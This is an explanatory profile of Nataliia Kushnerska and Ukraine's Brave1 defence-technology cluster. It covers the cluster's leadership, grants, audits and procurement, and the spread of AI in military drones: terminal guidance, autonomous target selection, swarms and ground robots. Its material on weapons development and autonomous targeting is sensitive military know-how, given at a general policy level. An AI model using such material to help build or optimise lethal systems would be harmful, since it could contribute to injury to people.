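# Nataliia Kushnerska on Ukraine's Brave1 cluster and AI-enabled military drones

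## Who Nataliia Kushnerska is and what Brave1 was set up to do

Nataliia Kushnerska is a Ukrainian manager who ran Brave1, the government platform that funds, tests and promotes new defence technology, from its launch in April 2023 until June 2025. English texts often spell her first name Natalia. Brave1 chose which Ukrainian weapons start-ups the state would support during the war with Russia, so when she named a technology the army lacked, she was also telling companies where funding would probably go. Her job also gave her a reason to present the programme well, and most published figures about Brave1 come from her, her successors or the ministry above them.

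### From an events agency to a robot maker

Her published background is in organising people, with little sign of engineering or military work. A short biography from her time at Brave1, *Nataliia Kushnerska*, lists 15 years as general manager of Diplomat Service, an events agency, where she led more than 50 projects in Ukraine and abroad. She also advised the first deputy minister of economy. From early 2023 she was chief operations officer of Brave1, responsible for its dealings with government institutions, developers, investment funds and start-ups. Going by that description, her job was mostly to bring together people who seldom dealt with one another, and her events experience may well have suited her to it.

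Sources differ on her title. The biography lists her as chief operations officer. The Ministry of Digital Transformation ("the digital ministry" below), which oversaw Brave1, described her as its head from April 2023, in a statement carried in UNN's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation announced the new director*. By August 2025 the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua was calling her the former CEO. But dev.ua's *Brave1 and the Ukrainian Startup Fund united under "one roof"*, from February 2025, links to a story about a "former BRAVE1 CEO" in charge of an Estonian company's anti-drone factory in Ukraine, apparently a different person. Most likely, Kushnerska began with the operations title and was the public head of the organisation throughout. It is unclear when, or whether, her title formally changed.

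In February 2025 the government combined Brave1 with the Ukrainian Startup Fund, which gives grants to civilian companies, and made Kushnerska director of the resulting Innovation Development Fund. The ministry credited her with hundreds of developments already in use at the front and with fully launching Ukraine's markets for ground robots and jamming equipment.

She was director for about four months. On 3 June 2025 the ministry announced that she was leaving for a new role within its "ecosystem", according to dev.ua's *Top managers are being replaced at the Innovation Development Fund*. If she took that role, she held it only briefly, because by August she had joined Roboneers, a private manufacturer, as chief operating officer. dev.ua's *Former Brave1 CEO Natalia Kushnerska joins Roboneers, a company that produces drones* quotes her calling the move "a commitment". Roboneers, founded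 in 2014, makes drones, software, ground robots and a remotely controlled gun turret called ShaBlya ("sabre"). Since August 2025 she has therefore spoken about the promise of battlefield robots as an executive of a company that sells them.

Her current job is less certain. IT Arena's undated speaker biography, *Natalia Kushnerska*, lists her as still at Roboneers. There is no sign that she has moved since, but there is also no firm confirmation that she still held the post at the end of 2026.

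### What Brave1 was for

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera, usually through goggles. Pilots often use it only once, flying it into a vehicle or trench with an explosive charge.

The drone's weak point is its radio link. Commands travel from the pilot to the drone and pictures travel back, and an enemy transmitter that floods either channel with noise can cut the pilot off. This is called jamming, and it is the part of electronic warfare that matters most to drone makers. It also works against satellite navigation, because satellite signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Jamming a drone's radio link works better at close range, because the drone's receiver has to pick the pilot's signal out of noise that gets louder as the drone nears the jammer. One Ukrainian backpack jammer, the AD Counter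 FPV, reportedly protects a 250-metre radius when the enemy pilot is 3 kilometres away. Drone makers respond to jamming by changing frequencies, and jammer makers follow them. A design that works today can be nearly useless some months later, so a product that takes a year to approve may be obsolete by then.

Ground robots are uncrewed vehicles that do jobs that would otherwise put soldiers at risk. UNITED24's *66 Robots Purchased Thanks to UKRNAFTA Are on the Frontlines* (2026) describes two kinds. The Ratel S destroys targets, mainly armoured vehicles. The Sirko-S1 carries up to 200 kilograms of cargo, evacuates people, scouts and helps clear mines.

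Companies also need codification, the official approval and NATO-style cataloguing required before the Ukrainian state can buy a product routinely. The defence ministry grants it to individual products. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry Codifies BlueBird Tech’s Bebradrone* reports the codification of an uncrewed aircraft that takes off from a pneumatic catapult. Without codification, a company could have a working machine that soldiers were asking for and still lack a regular way to sell it to the state. Donations have partly filled this and other gaps in supply. UNITED24, the state's fundraising platform, bought the 66 robots in its January 2026 notice with money from the oil company Ukrnafta.

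Brave1 was the government's attempt to shorten the route from inventor to soldier. Officials presented it in Kyiv on 26 April 2023, and the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Defense tech to become one of the rapid economic growth drivers* (2023) names six founders:

- the Ministry of Economy
- the Ministry of Defence
- the Ministry of Digital Transformation
- the Ministry of Strategic Industries
- the General Staff of the Armed Forces
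- the National Security and Defence Council

The notice calls the new platform a "single window" through which companies, the military, investors, volunteer funds and the state could deal with one another. The phrase implies that developers might previously have had to find the right person in several of those bodies separately. A developer would now submit a project through one website, and military experts would examine it. Projects they rated highly could get a grant and further support. Brave1 would also look for Ukrainian developers who could solve problems the forces had raised, show new equipment to the military, and collect feedback on how it performed.

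The founders also had a commercial purpose. Yuliia Svyrydenko, then economy minister, said at the launch that defeating Russia was the one main goal for now, but she predicted that defence technology would drive economic growth after the war, and pointed to Jeep and Motorola as brands with wartime or military roots. Her deputy, Ihor Fomenko, promised help with patents and with finding investors. So from its first day Brave1 aimed both to supply an army at war and to promote an industry. These aims usually agree, but they can conflict over which products deserve attention, since an investor may value something that a brigade has no immediate use for.

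The digital ministry took the lead among the six founders. Its press service said in Ukrinform's *More than 1,600 developments registered on Brave1 platform*, published a year after the launch, that Brave1 began at the ministry's initiative. ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025) relays an account by the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, that his ministry began coordinating defence innovation at the start of the full-scale invasion. The ministry helped bring in Starlink satellite internet and launched the Army of Drones, which grew into a wider programme for uncrewed systems. The arrangement was odd because a civilian ministry was steering the development of weapons that another ministry had to approve and the General Staff's soldiers had to use.

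Registrations on the platform grew quickly. In April 2024 the ministry counted more than 1,600 developments from 1,000 producers. By June 2025, when Kushnerska left, the count was above 3,600, and in May 2026 it passed 5,000, from about 2,500 companies. These figures count entries on a website, and some reporting has overstated what they mean. According to the dev.ua article of February 2025, Brave1 had "funded" the first 1,600 for $3.2 million, which would be about $2,000 each, but the ministry had only called them registered.

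Codification is a more demanding test. The ministry claimed that the number of codified products supported by Brave1 rose from 60 to 300 over the year to June 2025, which is still only about one for every twelve of the 3,600 developments on the platform. Some of the others were presumably early prototypes, and some makers may have got their products codified without Brave1's help. Even so, the 300 is a better guide than the 3,600 to how much new equipment the army could regularly buy.

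### Who has run it since

When Kushnerska left, two people took over her job. Viktor Rudenko became acting director of the Innovation Development Fund. He had spent more than 15 years in public administration and, since 2022, had worked on rules that made it easier for the state to buy new kinds of weapons. Andrii Hrytseniuk took charge of Brave1. He had worked in the IT departments of large banks before joining the digital ministry in 2023. His job description emphasised the military more than Kushnerska's had. He was to coordinate with the General Staff and individual units, alongside a leadership team of civilian and military specialists. The ministry also planned to bring 300 service members into its defence projects.

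In January 2026 Fedorov moved from the digital ministry to the defence ministry, and Brave1 soon looked likely to follow him. Oleksandr Borniakov, who had become acting digital minister, said in May that the government was discussing a transfer and would probably approve it. The cluster was then still formally under his ministry, according to dev.ua's *We are ready to transfer to them everything related to defense innovations*. At the end of June Hrytseniuk was also sure the transfer would happen, but saw no urgency. He argued in dev.ua's *Sooner or later it will happen* that Brave1 was a separate legal entity that already worked with both ministries, and that the question was "only a budget line under which ministry". But the digital ministry's 2026 budget put just under 5 billion hryvnias into the fund's capital, and whichever ministry controls that money has a strong say in what Brave1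 does.

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy then dismissed Fedorov on 16 July 2026, six months after he became defence minister, because Fedorov's relations with the army's commander, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, had broken down. Novikov (2026), in *Ukraine fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government shake-up*, describes a split between the military's old guard and younger innovators, and thousands of people demonstrated against the decision. In NPR's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle*, Fedorov accuses Syrskyi of blocking attempts to modernise, while Zelenskyy says the two men could work together only with him as mediator. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine dismissed its defense minister in July*, reported that by late August Fedorov had agreed to advise Italy's defence minister.

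Fedorov's dismissal removed much of the reason to expect a quick transfer of Brave1. The plan had been to move it into a ministry run by Fedorov, who had overseen it from the beginning. On the day he was dismissed, he said people should watch what became of the digital ministry and Brave1. *Федоров* (Chernenko, 2026) took its headline from that remark. The new prime minister chose Oksana Ferchuk, a former deputy defence minister, to lead the digital ministry.

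Ihor Fedirko, who leads an association of Ukrainian arms makers, had expected Brave1 to become the channel through which data from the front reached the defence ministry and the General Staff. Instead, the two bodies created separate "competence centres" for that purpose, he said in RBC-Ukraine's *Чи стане Brave1 українською DARPA та чи буде зброя на фронті*, and in August 2026 the centres still had no appointed heads. Fedirko called Brave1 the best thing to have happened in Ukrainian defence technology and a possible first step towards a Ukrainian version of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He speaks for companies that Brave1 funds, so his praise is less informative than his complaint about the centres, which suggests that Brave1's standing with manufacturers had not given it a settled role in deciding what the army buys.

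Borniakov left the ministry in July and came back in August as chairman of Brave1's supervisory board. He wanted grants to lead to serial production for the armed forces and a system for exports, according to dev.ua's *Oleksandr Bornyakov headed the Supervisory Board of the Brave1 cluster*. Two months later Hrytseniuk resigned as head of Brave1, as Militarnyi's *Andrii Hrytseniuk Steps Down as Head of Brave1 Defense Cluster* (2026) reported on 19 October. Brave1 named no successor that day. Rudenko, who had been acting head of the fund for sixteen months, would stay in that role, and the chief operating officer, Iryna Zabolotna, would concentrate on developing Brave1 during the transition, according to LB.ua's *Андрій Гриценюк йде з посади СЕО Brave1* (2026).

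This still seems to be the arrangement in early December 2026, with Zabolotna managing Brave1 day to day, Rudenko heading the fund, Borniakov chairing the board, and the post of chief executive vacant. The transfer also seems unfinished. The digital ministry announced Brave1's online portal for investors in the Cabinet of Ministers' notice *Мінцифри*, and LB.ua's *Brave1 запускає інвестиційну платформу для інвесторів та виробників озброєння* (2026) dates the portal's opening to 3 November. That same week, the defence ministry was working with Brave1 to expand the use of jam-resistant group control for drones, according to Ukrinform's *Міноборони та Brave1 масштабують технологію групового керування дронами, стійку до РЕБ*. Neither ministry appears to have announced a formal handover.

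## Taking a new weapon from a workshop to the front: grants, tests and contracts

Kushnerska described Brave1's procedure in detail in Ukrinform's *Lots of countries are currently reviewing their own weapons systems* (2025), published in April, shortly before she left the organization. She said that Ukraine already had plenty of new technology when Brave1 opened, but that makers had trouble getting it codified and selling it to the state. She also said that volunteers were using donated money to supply most of the drones at the front.

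Brave1 offers teams a fixed route. A team registers, staff check it for ties to Russia, and military experts score its product. The team can then apply for a grant. A separate group of experts reviews the application, and a supervisory board approves or refuses it. After that, the product goes through trials at a proving ground and in combat, then codification, and some teams receive a state contract.

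### Getting in and getting a grant

At first Brave1 welcomed almost anyone, including students and very small teams. Kushnerska wanted to build a community of manufacturers, and she thought a small team might well have a unique product that soldiers needed. Brave1 could see the whole market, so it could introduce such a team to a suitable manufacturer.

Brave1 later began to narrow its grants to what the front needed most. In 2025 the grant programme still covered 70 technological areas, according to dev.ua's *Brave1 launches new grants worth UAH 2.7 billion for defense technologies*. The 2026 programme has 53 priorities, which Brave1 chose with the armed forces, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who succeeded Kushnerska at Brave1, said in January 2026 in dev.ua's *We've made a huge leap. But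 there's still room to jump* that Brave1 takes a product off its list of top priorities once enough companies make it. Ordinary FPV drones and supply robots had already been removed.

To screen for Russian ties, the fund's grant rules of May 2024 exclude applicants that operate in occupied territory, have subsidiaries in Russia or Belarus, or have ultimate owners who are citizens of either country. They also exclude bankrupt companies and those that owe taxes.

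The military experts' score then determines how much a team can ask for. Under the 2024 rules, a product needed at least 4 points overall and 4 for readiness to qualify for UAH 500,000, and at least 5 on both for the maximum of UAH 2 million. Early on, 305 of 583 submitted projects had passed this stage, according to the Ministry of Strategic Industries of Ukraine's *Ukrainian developers receive over $1 million in grants for defense technologies*, though some of the others may still have been waiting for a decision.

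Military experts judge the quality of the product, and grant experts judge whether funding would help. Three anonymous grant experts each mark the application out of 10, usually taking about three working days. Half the marks are for how far the grant would advance the product, and half are for whether the team can meet its own targets. Applications that average below 6 are rejected, and the board decides on the rest by majority vote. The budget can cover at most six months, and normally no more than half of it can go on wages. The fund can demand its money back from anyone who gave false information or broke the rules.

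The Accounting Chamber, Ukraine's state audit body, examined the period from January 2024 to June 2025. Kushnerska ran Brave1 for nearly all of that time. In December 2025 the Chamber reported that the board could disregard the scores and refuse funding without giving a reason. It also found that the fund had failed to document some applicants' pitches and had not followed its own rules when financing some projects.

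By May 2026 the fund had carried out seven of the eight recommendations the auditors made to it, according to the Accounting Chamber's follow-up note. In grant competitions, the board must now record its reasons for rejecting a project with a higher score. The fund must also record pitches on video and keep the recordings for three years.

### Trials, codification and the contract

At Brave1's "demo days", soldiers try new products at a proving ground in realistic scenarios. Products that do well go on to trials in combat. Kushnerska credited soldiers' feedback with much of Ukraine's speed. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports this. It describes company engineers working in workshops and repair vans near the front, where they can see how their systems perform and change them quickly.

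Brave1 gives makers templates for the design documents that official examiners expect for codification. It also invites the defence ministry, the General Staff and the Defence Procurement Agency, the state's central weapons buyer, to watch the trials, and supplies data on companies whose codified products have passed them. The defence ministry signs the contracts, which account for most of the money, so Brave1 controls the early steps but can only influence this last one.

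The ministry knew it was slow, and in 2023 it set up its own accelerator, which CSIS says was meant to cut the time it took to bring in new equipment from more than two years to about 45 days. Kushnerska's complaints in 2025 suggest that many products were still taking much longer.

### How much money, and for whom

The first grants were worth $5,000, and Kushnerska said many teams valued the money mainly as a sign that the state needed them. UNN's *The Brave1 defense cluster has already provided 186 grants worth $3.2 million* gives an early total, which averages about $17,000 per grant. By April 2025 a team could get between UAH 500,000 and UAH 8 million (roughly $12,000 to $200,000).

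At that point Brave1 (2025) reported more than 540 grants worth UAH 2.2 billion. The average was about UAH 4 million, but few recipients got close to that amount. The fund also runs competitions in which companies develop a product to a technical specification, and these contracts are far larger than ordinary grants. In the eighteen months that the auditors examined, 437 ordinary grants came to UAH 745 million, or about UAH 1.7 million each. Ten competition contracts came to UAH 2.25 billion, or about UAH 225 million each, which was three-quarters of the combined total.

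The state paid UAH 1.5 billion into the fund in 2024, according to the digital ministry's budget report, and budgeted UAH 2.9 billion for 2025. Kushnerska said that UAH 650 million of the 2025 money was for ordinary grants and more than UAH 2 billion was for competitions that the security and defence forces had requested.

The latest totals, from September 2026, are in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн* (2026). Since 2023 Brave1 had awarded more than 1,000 grants worth UAH 6.2 billion:

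| Programme | Awards | Total (UAH) | Average (UAH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grant programme | 977 | 2.3 billion | 2.4 million |
| Special grants for missiles and AI | 20 | 145 million | 7.3 million |
| Competitions | 34 | 3.7 billion | 109 million |
| EU-funded grants for interceptors and radars | 11 | 81 million | 7.4 million |

The typical recipient of a Brave1 grant is a small workshop, but about 60 percent of the grant money has gone to 34 competition projects in fields such as cruise and ballistic missiles, anti-aircraft systems, autonomy and explosives.

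Even these sums are small beside what the state spends on finished weapons. CSIS puts the 2024 budget for buying drones at UAH 58.8 billion, about 40 times Brave1's budget for that year. In RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів* (2026), Hrytseniuk called the grants unnoticeable next to procurement but argued that they pay off if they make a weapon cheaper or more effective, because the army then buys it in such large quantities.

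### Robots, interceptors and the 80 percent

Brave1 began with ground robots because, Kushnerska said, Ukraine has fewer people than Russia and machines should fight in their place. She said that no ground robot had been codified before Brave1 started, and that more than 50 had been by April 2025. (The English interview has "more than five dozen", but Ukrinform's summary gives the same phrase, used of jammers, as "more than 50".) The first example she listed of a product already in service was the ShaBlya turret. She did not name its maker, Roboneers, which she had joined by August.

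The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated in March 2026 that Ukrainian companies had produced $252 million worth of ground robots in 2025, six times as much as the year before. More than 50 companies were active, but a few took most of the revenue. Supply and evacuation robots made up 61 percent of the market, so robots were replacing people mainly on dangerous journeys and much less often in fighting.

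It is harder to tell how much Brave1 contributed to this growth. The platform was involved from the start and has given 199 grants for ground robots, a fifth of all awards in its main programme. But KSE Institute also attributes the growth to wartime demand, simpler regulation and foreign partners, and it consulted Brave1's experts for its study.

Interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, came out of what Kushnerska called Brave1's second stage, when it began developing specific products the forces had requested. Hrytseniuk dates the programme to 2024. Units first used interceptors against Russian reconnaissance drones and only later against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. Brave1 helped with the aircraft, radars, software and crew training, and by January 2026 dozens of companies were making interceptors. KSE Institute says the market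 took off only in 2025, which fits a 2024 start for the programme. Some interceptors had other origins. Ukrainian military specialists designed Octopus, one of the best, with British engineers, and the state then licensed it to private companies free of charge.

Brave1 also missed some developments. Kushnerska admitted that Russia had taken the lead in fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable that carries commands and video, so jamming cannot cut the link. She thought it was generally difficult to know what to work on today for tomorrow's battlefield.

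Ukrinform asked Kushnerska what percentage of the products at the front came from Brave1's members, and she answered with figures about companies. She said that about 90 percent of the makers of drones and ground robots were members and that, although a general estimate was difficult, perhaps at least 80 percent of all defence-tech companies were registered. In its introduction to the interview, however, Ukrinform wrote that about 80 percent of the high-tech weapons in use had "roots in Brave1". Ukrinform's news summary *ShaBlia turrets, Rys platforms, Liut combat robot* also credits Brave1 participants with creating about 80 percent of the defence-tech solutions used at the front.

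Nothing in her quoted answers supports this, though the journalists may have had another source. A share of companies can be very different from a share of weapons, especially where a few firms make most of the output. Even a correct figure for members' products would not show what Brave1 had contributed, because a company can design a successful drone before it registers.

Hrytseniuk suggested a different measure of success. Brave1 had gone to court for a refund in only 11 cases out of more than 800 grants, which he compared with venture capital, where one success in ten may be enough. The comparison is too favourable to Brave1, because it sues as a last resort when a company fails to meet its conditions, and the 11 cases therefore leave out every company that spent its grant properly but still sold nothing. His other figure is more informative: more than 100 now successful companies had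 received grants early on.

The auditors confirmed that some of the funded products were codified and in combat use, but wrote that weak reporting made the grants' results hard to assess. The fund had met only 25 to 85 percent of its various planned targets, and the official quality indicators mostly tracked how much money had gone in and out. The fund had also signed 329 grant contracts, worth UAH 507 million, before it formally defined the programme's goals and priorities in February 2025. According to ArmyInform, Fedorov publicised the same audit as proof that the grants were effective, which was a generous reading. New rules adopted in May 2026 require the fund to follow each product after the grant ends, including whether it goes into production and whether the forces use it.

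### More weapons than money

Kushnerska said the main problem at the contract stage was that many companies had expanded while budgets remained limited, so they could make more than the state would order. CSIS reports estimates for 2024 of $20 billion in industrial capacity and at most $6 billion for procurement. It also cites a survey of defence companies in which 38 percent had more than half of their capacity idle and 85 percent were considering a move abroad. Brave1 could do little about this, and may even have increased the number of companies waiting for orders by helping more of them reach production.

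Kushnerska also complained that codification and contracting could take so long that a product needed an upgrade before it reached a soldier. Industry executives told CSIS that Russian forces once took a month or more to adapt to a new Ukrainian technology, but now sometimes needed two or three days. No approval procedure can keep up with that, so products have to keep changing after the state has ordered them.

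Kushnerska proposed a more flexible contract that would let the two sides quickly update the specifications during the work. The maker would have a firm order to plan around, and the army would get the current version of the product instead of the one that passed its tests months earlier.

The more often a contract's specification changes, the harder it is for the buyer to show that a company delivered late or delivered the wrong thing, and the state was already struggling to hold suppliers to their contracts. The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine's *Procurement and Development of Weapons and Military Equipment in 2024–2025* (2026) reported problems with the timing, volume and quality of deliveries. At the start of 2026, suppliers were overdue on contracts for which the state had already paid UAH 66 billion. More than 90 percent of the procurement the auditors examined had involved no competition.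 Flexible contracts could still work for drones and jammers, but they would need close supervision.

The digital ministry opened Brave1 Market, an online catalogue that started with more than 1,000 products, at the cluster's second anniversary in April 2025. A unit picks a product, contacts the maker and buys it directly with its own funds. Units can also buy uncodified products, so a maker with a willing customer no longer has to wait for codification. Sensitive items are in a closed section that only verified soldiers can reach, through Delta, the army's battlefield information system. Fedorov compared the Market to Amazon and said that soldiers often did not know that a useful product already existed.

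Units can now also pay with "combat points", which they earn for hitting enemy targets. Hrytseniuk told RBC-Ukraine that by July 2026 the Market had sold more than UAH 35 billion worth of drones in a year, and that since the spring units had been spending about UAH 5 billion a month in points alone. By comparison, the auditors' total for weapons procurement was UAH 614 billion. Hrytseniuk also told dev.ua that deliveries had become much faster and that sales had risen sharply for good companies without central orders, some of which had been using only 10 to 20 percent of their capacity.

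The points system, on which much of the buying depends, has critics. dev.ua's interviewer suggested to Hrytseniuk that units chasing points had stopped sharing information with their neighbours. He said he had seen no sign of this, though he thought there might be isolated cases. He acknowledged that the first version gave no points for laying mines, and that Brave1 changed this after units complained.

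### The "zoo of technologies"

Buying like this leaves the army with many different kinds of equipment. Kushnerska called this a "zoo of technologies" and defended it. She said that brigades had their own money, and that in a war for the country's existence she did not want soldiers to fight "only with what they are offered". Hrytseniuk argued much the same in 2026, saying that when someone in Kyiv makes the final choice, the weapons arrive late and are not quite what the soldiers expected.

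Using many different systems causes problems. A brigade with five models of ground robot needs spare parts and trained operators for all five, and one unit's jammer can cut off another unit's drones. KSE Institute recommends investing in tools that prevent this interference, and sees value in moving electronic warfare from standalone devices towards systems that work together. More broadly, CSIS found no long-term strategy for military AI in Ukraine, with institutions competing for resources and small companies working separately. It recommends a single strategy to reduce waste.

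These are good reasons for more coordination, but neither organisation tested the approach Kushnerska was defending. KSE Institute was writing for investors and CSIS was writing about AI, and neither compared brigades that chose their own equipment with brigades that were assigned it.

Some of the evidence in the CSIS report supports her, because it describes two cases in which soldiers chose freely and ended up with a common system. Volunteers built Delta while the military was developing an official system, Dzvin, for similar purposes. Dzvin was held up by bureaucracy and corruption, and officials told CSIS that Delta is now the standard in practice. Volunteers also built Kropyva, an artillery program that 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian artillery units have adopted.

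I expect this to happen less readily with machines. Software costs almost nothing to copy and becomes more useful as more units share it, but a brigade gains little when its neighbour buys the same robot. A sensible compromise might be to let brigades choose their machines while the state sets common standards for radio links and data.

It is unclear who would set them. The auditors found that Ukraine had no proper strategy for defence innovation before 2025, and that the one approved at the end of 2024 covered only the digital part. They asked the digital ministry to consider clearer rules for choosing priorities together with the defence ministry and the General Staff. The digital ministry replied in spring 2026 that it would draft changes once the fund had moved to the defence ministry. Parliament was meanwhile considering two competing bills on defence innovation, both registered in early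 May, according to its research department's assessment of one of them.

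## Putting AI into drones: what she planned and what has happened since

Kushnerska wanted AI in weapons because of manpower and jamming. Russia has more soldiers than Ukraine, and she argued in the Kyiv Independent's *What to expect from Ukraine’s defense innovation in 2025*, and to Ukrinform, that ground robots could make up for the shortage. Jamming was a reason to let machines do more without their operators. In July 2024, Max Makarchuk, who led Brave1's work on AI, said in Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* that Brave1 was already planning for a front line where pilots had no connection to their drones.

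A soldier who drives a robot by remote control is out of danger but still busy driving it. For one soldier to do the work of several, or for a drone to finish its attack after jamming cuts the radio link, the machine has to operate partly on its own.

Kushnerska listed priorities for 2025 in the Atlantic Council's *Missiles, AI, and drone swarms*. She wrote that in 2024 Ukraine had developed drones that could stay locked on a target chosen by their operator, and that developers were working on drones that would use AI throughout the flight. She also expected Ukraine to start moving towards wider use of drone swarms in 2025, with one operator directing each swarm.

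### Holding a target the pilot has chosen

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone to its target during the last stretch of flight. The pilot finds a target on the drone's video and marks it, and the software steers from there. If jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, the drone continues to the target instead of crashing or flying past. The pilot still decides what to attack, but can't call the drone back once the link is lost.

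Makarchuk's figures from 2024 suggest how much this might be worth. He said that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent, and he predicted about 80 percent for drones with AI. Dividing 1 by the hit rate gives the average number of drones needed for one hit:

| | Hit rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Most FPV units, 2024 | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
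| New pilots, 2024 | as low as 10% | 10 |
| With AI (forecast) | about 80% | 1.25 |

Makarchuk estimated that a simple targeting system would add about $150 to the price of a drone. For a unit that already hit its targets half the time, the system would save money only if an ordinary drone cost more than $250. If his forecast was right, new pilots had the most to gain, because the system would replace ten of their drones with one or two and so save money at almost any drone price.

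Nobody seems to have published measured hit rates since then. The closest substitute is CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from early 2025, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, and that soldiers could learn to use such systems in between half an hour and a day. These numbers are close to Makarchuk's forecast, but many interviewees make these systems or had chosen to buy them. CSIS also notes that precision was not very high, and that forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

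Frontliner's *AI soldier*, written after four years of war, states that computer vision raised the success rate from 30 to 80 percent, but gives no source. The first figure matches the bottom of Makarchuk's 2024 range and the second matches his prediction, so the article may be presenting a forecast as a result. The defence ministry opened an AI centre called A1 in March 2026. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (June 2026), the centre's head, Danylo Tsvok (also spelled Tsvyok), said it was still working out with army units how to measure AI's contribution.

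The technology may also have worked less well than CSIS's figures suggest. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, found that neither side had used AI drones at scale. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but small quadcopters had trouble following moving targets and FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat. Both may be right, since CSIS's average could cover larger aircraft with better cameras.

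Kushnerska wrote that AI was "already widely used on the battlefield". That was fair for software that analyses drone footage, her example, but much less so for the drones themselves. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones, so about one in 200 had the technology. Many units turned instead to fibre-optic drones, which were easier to produce in quantity.

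Terminal guidance has since become more common. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), from late October, reports that dozens of units use a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that steers itself for the last 500 metres. At the company's own test in a field outside Kyiv, NPR's reporter watched a pilot select a moving car and let go of the controls while the drone flew to it. That test is weak evidence of how the drone performs under fire. Still, the first of Kushnerska's three stages has clearly reached the front, though nobody has said how many of these drones the army uses or how often they hit their targets.

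### AI for the whole flight

A drone that uses AI throughout its flight would navigate without satellite signals, search for targets and then attack. If the software may choose the target, a person decides only where to send the drone and what it should look for. Otherwise a person must choose the target, which requires a working link when the drone finds something, and jamming may have cut that link. Kushnerska does not say in her article which of these she had in mind.

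Brave1's most ambitious claim of this kind came on 29 May 2025, just before she left. *Ukraine's AI-powered 'mother drone' sees first combat use, minister says* (Fratsyvir) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov announced a carrier aircraft that can take two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres behind enemy lines. Fedorov said that AI "independently identifies and selects targets", such as aircraft and air defences, and that a mission cost about $10,000. If he was right, the mother drone had gone well beyond terminal guidance. But the system was still in combat trials, and the Institute for the Study of War considered its effectiveness and real degree of autonomy unclear.

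Interceptors are a better-defined example. In June 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced that a drone from a company in the Brave1 cluster had destroyed a Shahed in Kharkiv region. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), the system automated 95 percent of the engagement, from launch to destruction, and left the operator one click. The percentage refers to the steps in a single interception, but an editor's note in LB.ua said the system automates "95 per cent of Shahed interceptions", which would be a far bigger achievement. Interception is also a relatively safe task to automate first, because a Shahed has nobody on board.

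CSIS found in 2025 that AI in Ukrainian drones still typically automated only part of the process of finding, selecting and engaging a target. Software existed for each of these tasks, and some developers thought combining them was no longer the main difficulty. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who uses the name Walrus says both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely.

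Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, explained why in an interview with Nover (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). She said a drone could combine target recognition with autonomous flight and decide to strike, but the military did not allow it because the software still made too many mistakes. By Bondar's account, poor reliability held back Kushnerska's second stage.

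### One operator, many drones

In February 2025 Kushnerska called drone swarms "a hot technology" and said Brave1 was working on five MVPs, early versions built to test the idea. One operator would be able to control "an entire group" instead of a single aircraft, according to dev.ua's *“It’s a hot technology”. Brave1 has 5 MVPs in drone swarms*. The outcome of the five projects is not publicly known.

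The Ukrainian company Swarmer has described such a system, in which its software lets each drone plan its own movements and predict what the others will do, and a person steps in only to approve strikes. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhiy Kupriienko, told Reuters in 2024 that human pilots struggled to run operations with more than five drones, but that AI would be able to handle hundreds. At the time, Swarmer had used the system in combat only experimentally.

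Approving strikes could become a bottleneck as swarms grow. If 20 drones find 20 targets at about the same time, the operator has to either check each one properly, which is slow, or approve them almost automatically, which makes the approval a weaker check.

People also use "swarm" loosely. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that long-range attacks sometimes involved about 20 drones, some of which distracted or destroyed air defences while the others flew to the target. CSIS reserves the term for drones that communicate, make decisions and adapt together, and found only small-scale experiments with such drones in Ukraine in 2025. Kushnerska had written that Ukraine must deploy swarms before the enemy did. By May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia was reportedly testing groups of two to six drones that chose their own targets and could strike without an operator's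 approval.

Ukraine was still testing swarms in 2026. In April, AP (2026) described developers testing tools for coordinating groups of drones, and Tsvok thought a networked battlefield, with smart weapons working together, could be three to five years away. In June he told LB.ua that swarms were being piloted and needed further development. In November the defence ministry worked with Brave1 on expanding jam-resistant group control, which suggests that simpler forms of coordination are spreading. But there is no good public evidence that true swarms are in routine use, so Kushnerska's timetable for this stage was too optimistic by at least a year.

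### Robots on the ground

Ground robots have spread quickly. President Zelenskyy announced in April 2026 that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russian soldiers there had surrendered. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) adds that robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year. They carried out over 10,000 in April, mostly to move supplies, according to The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026).

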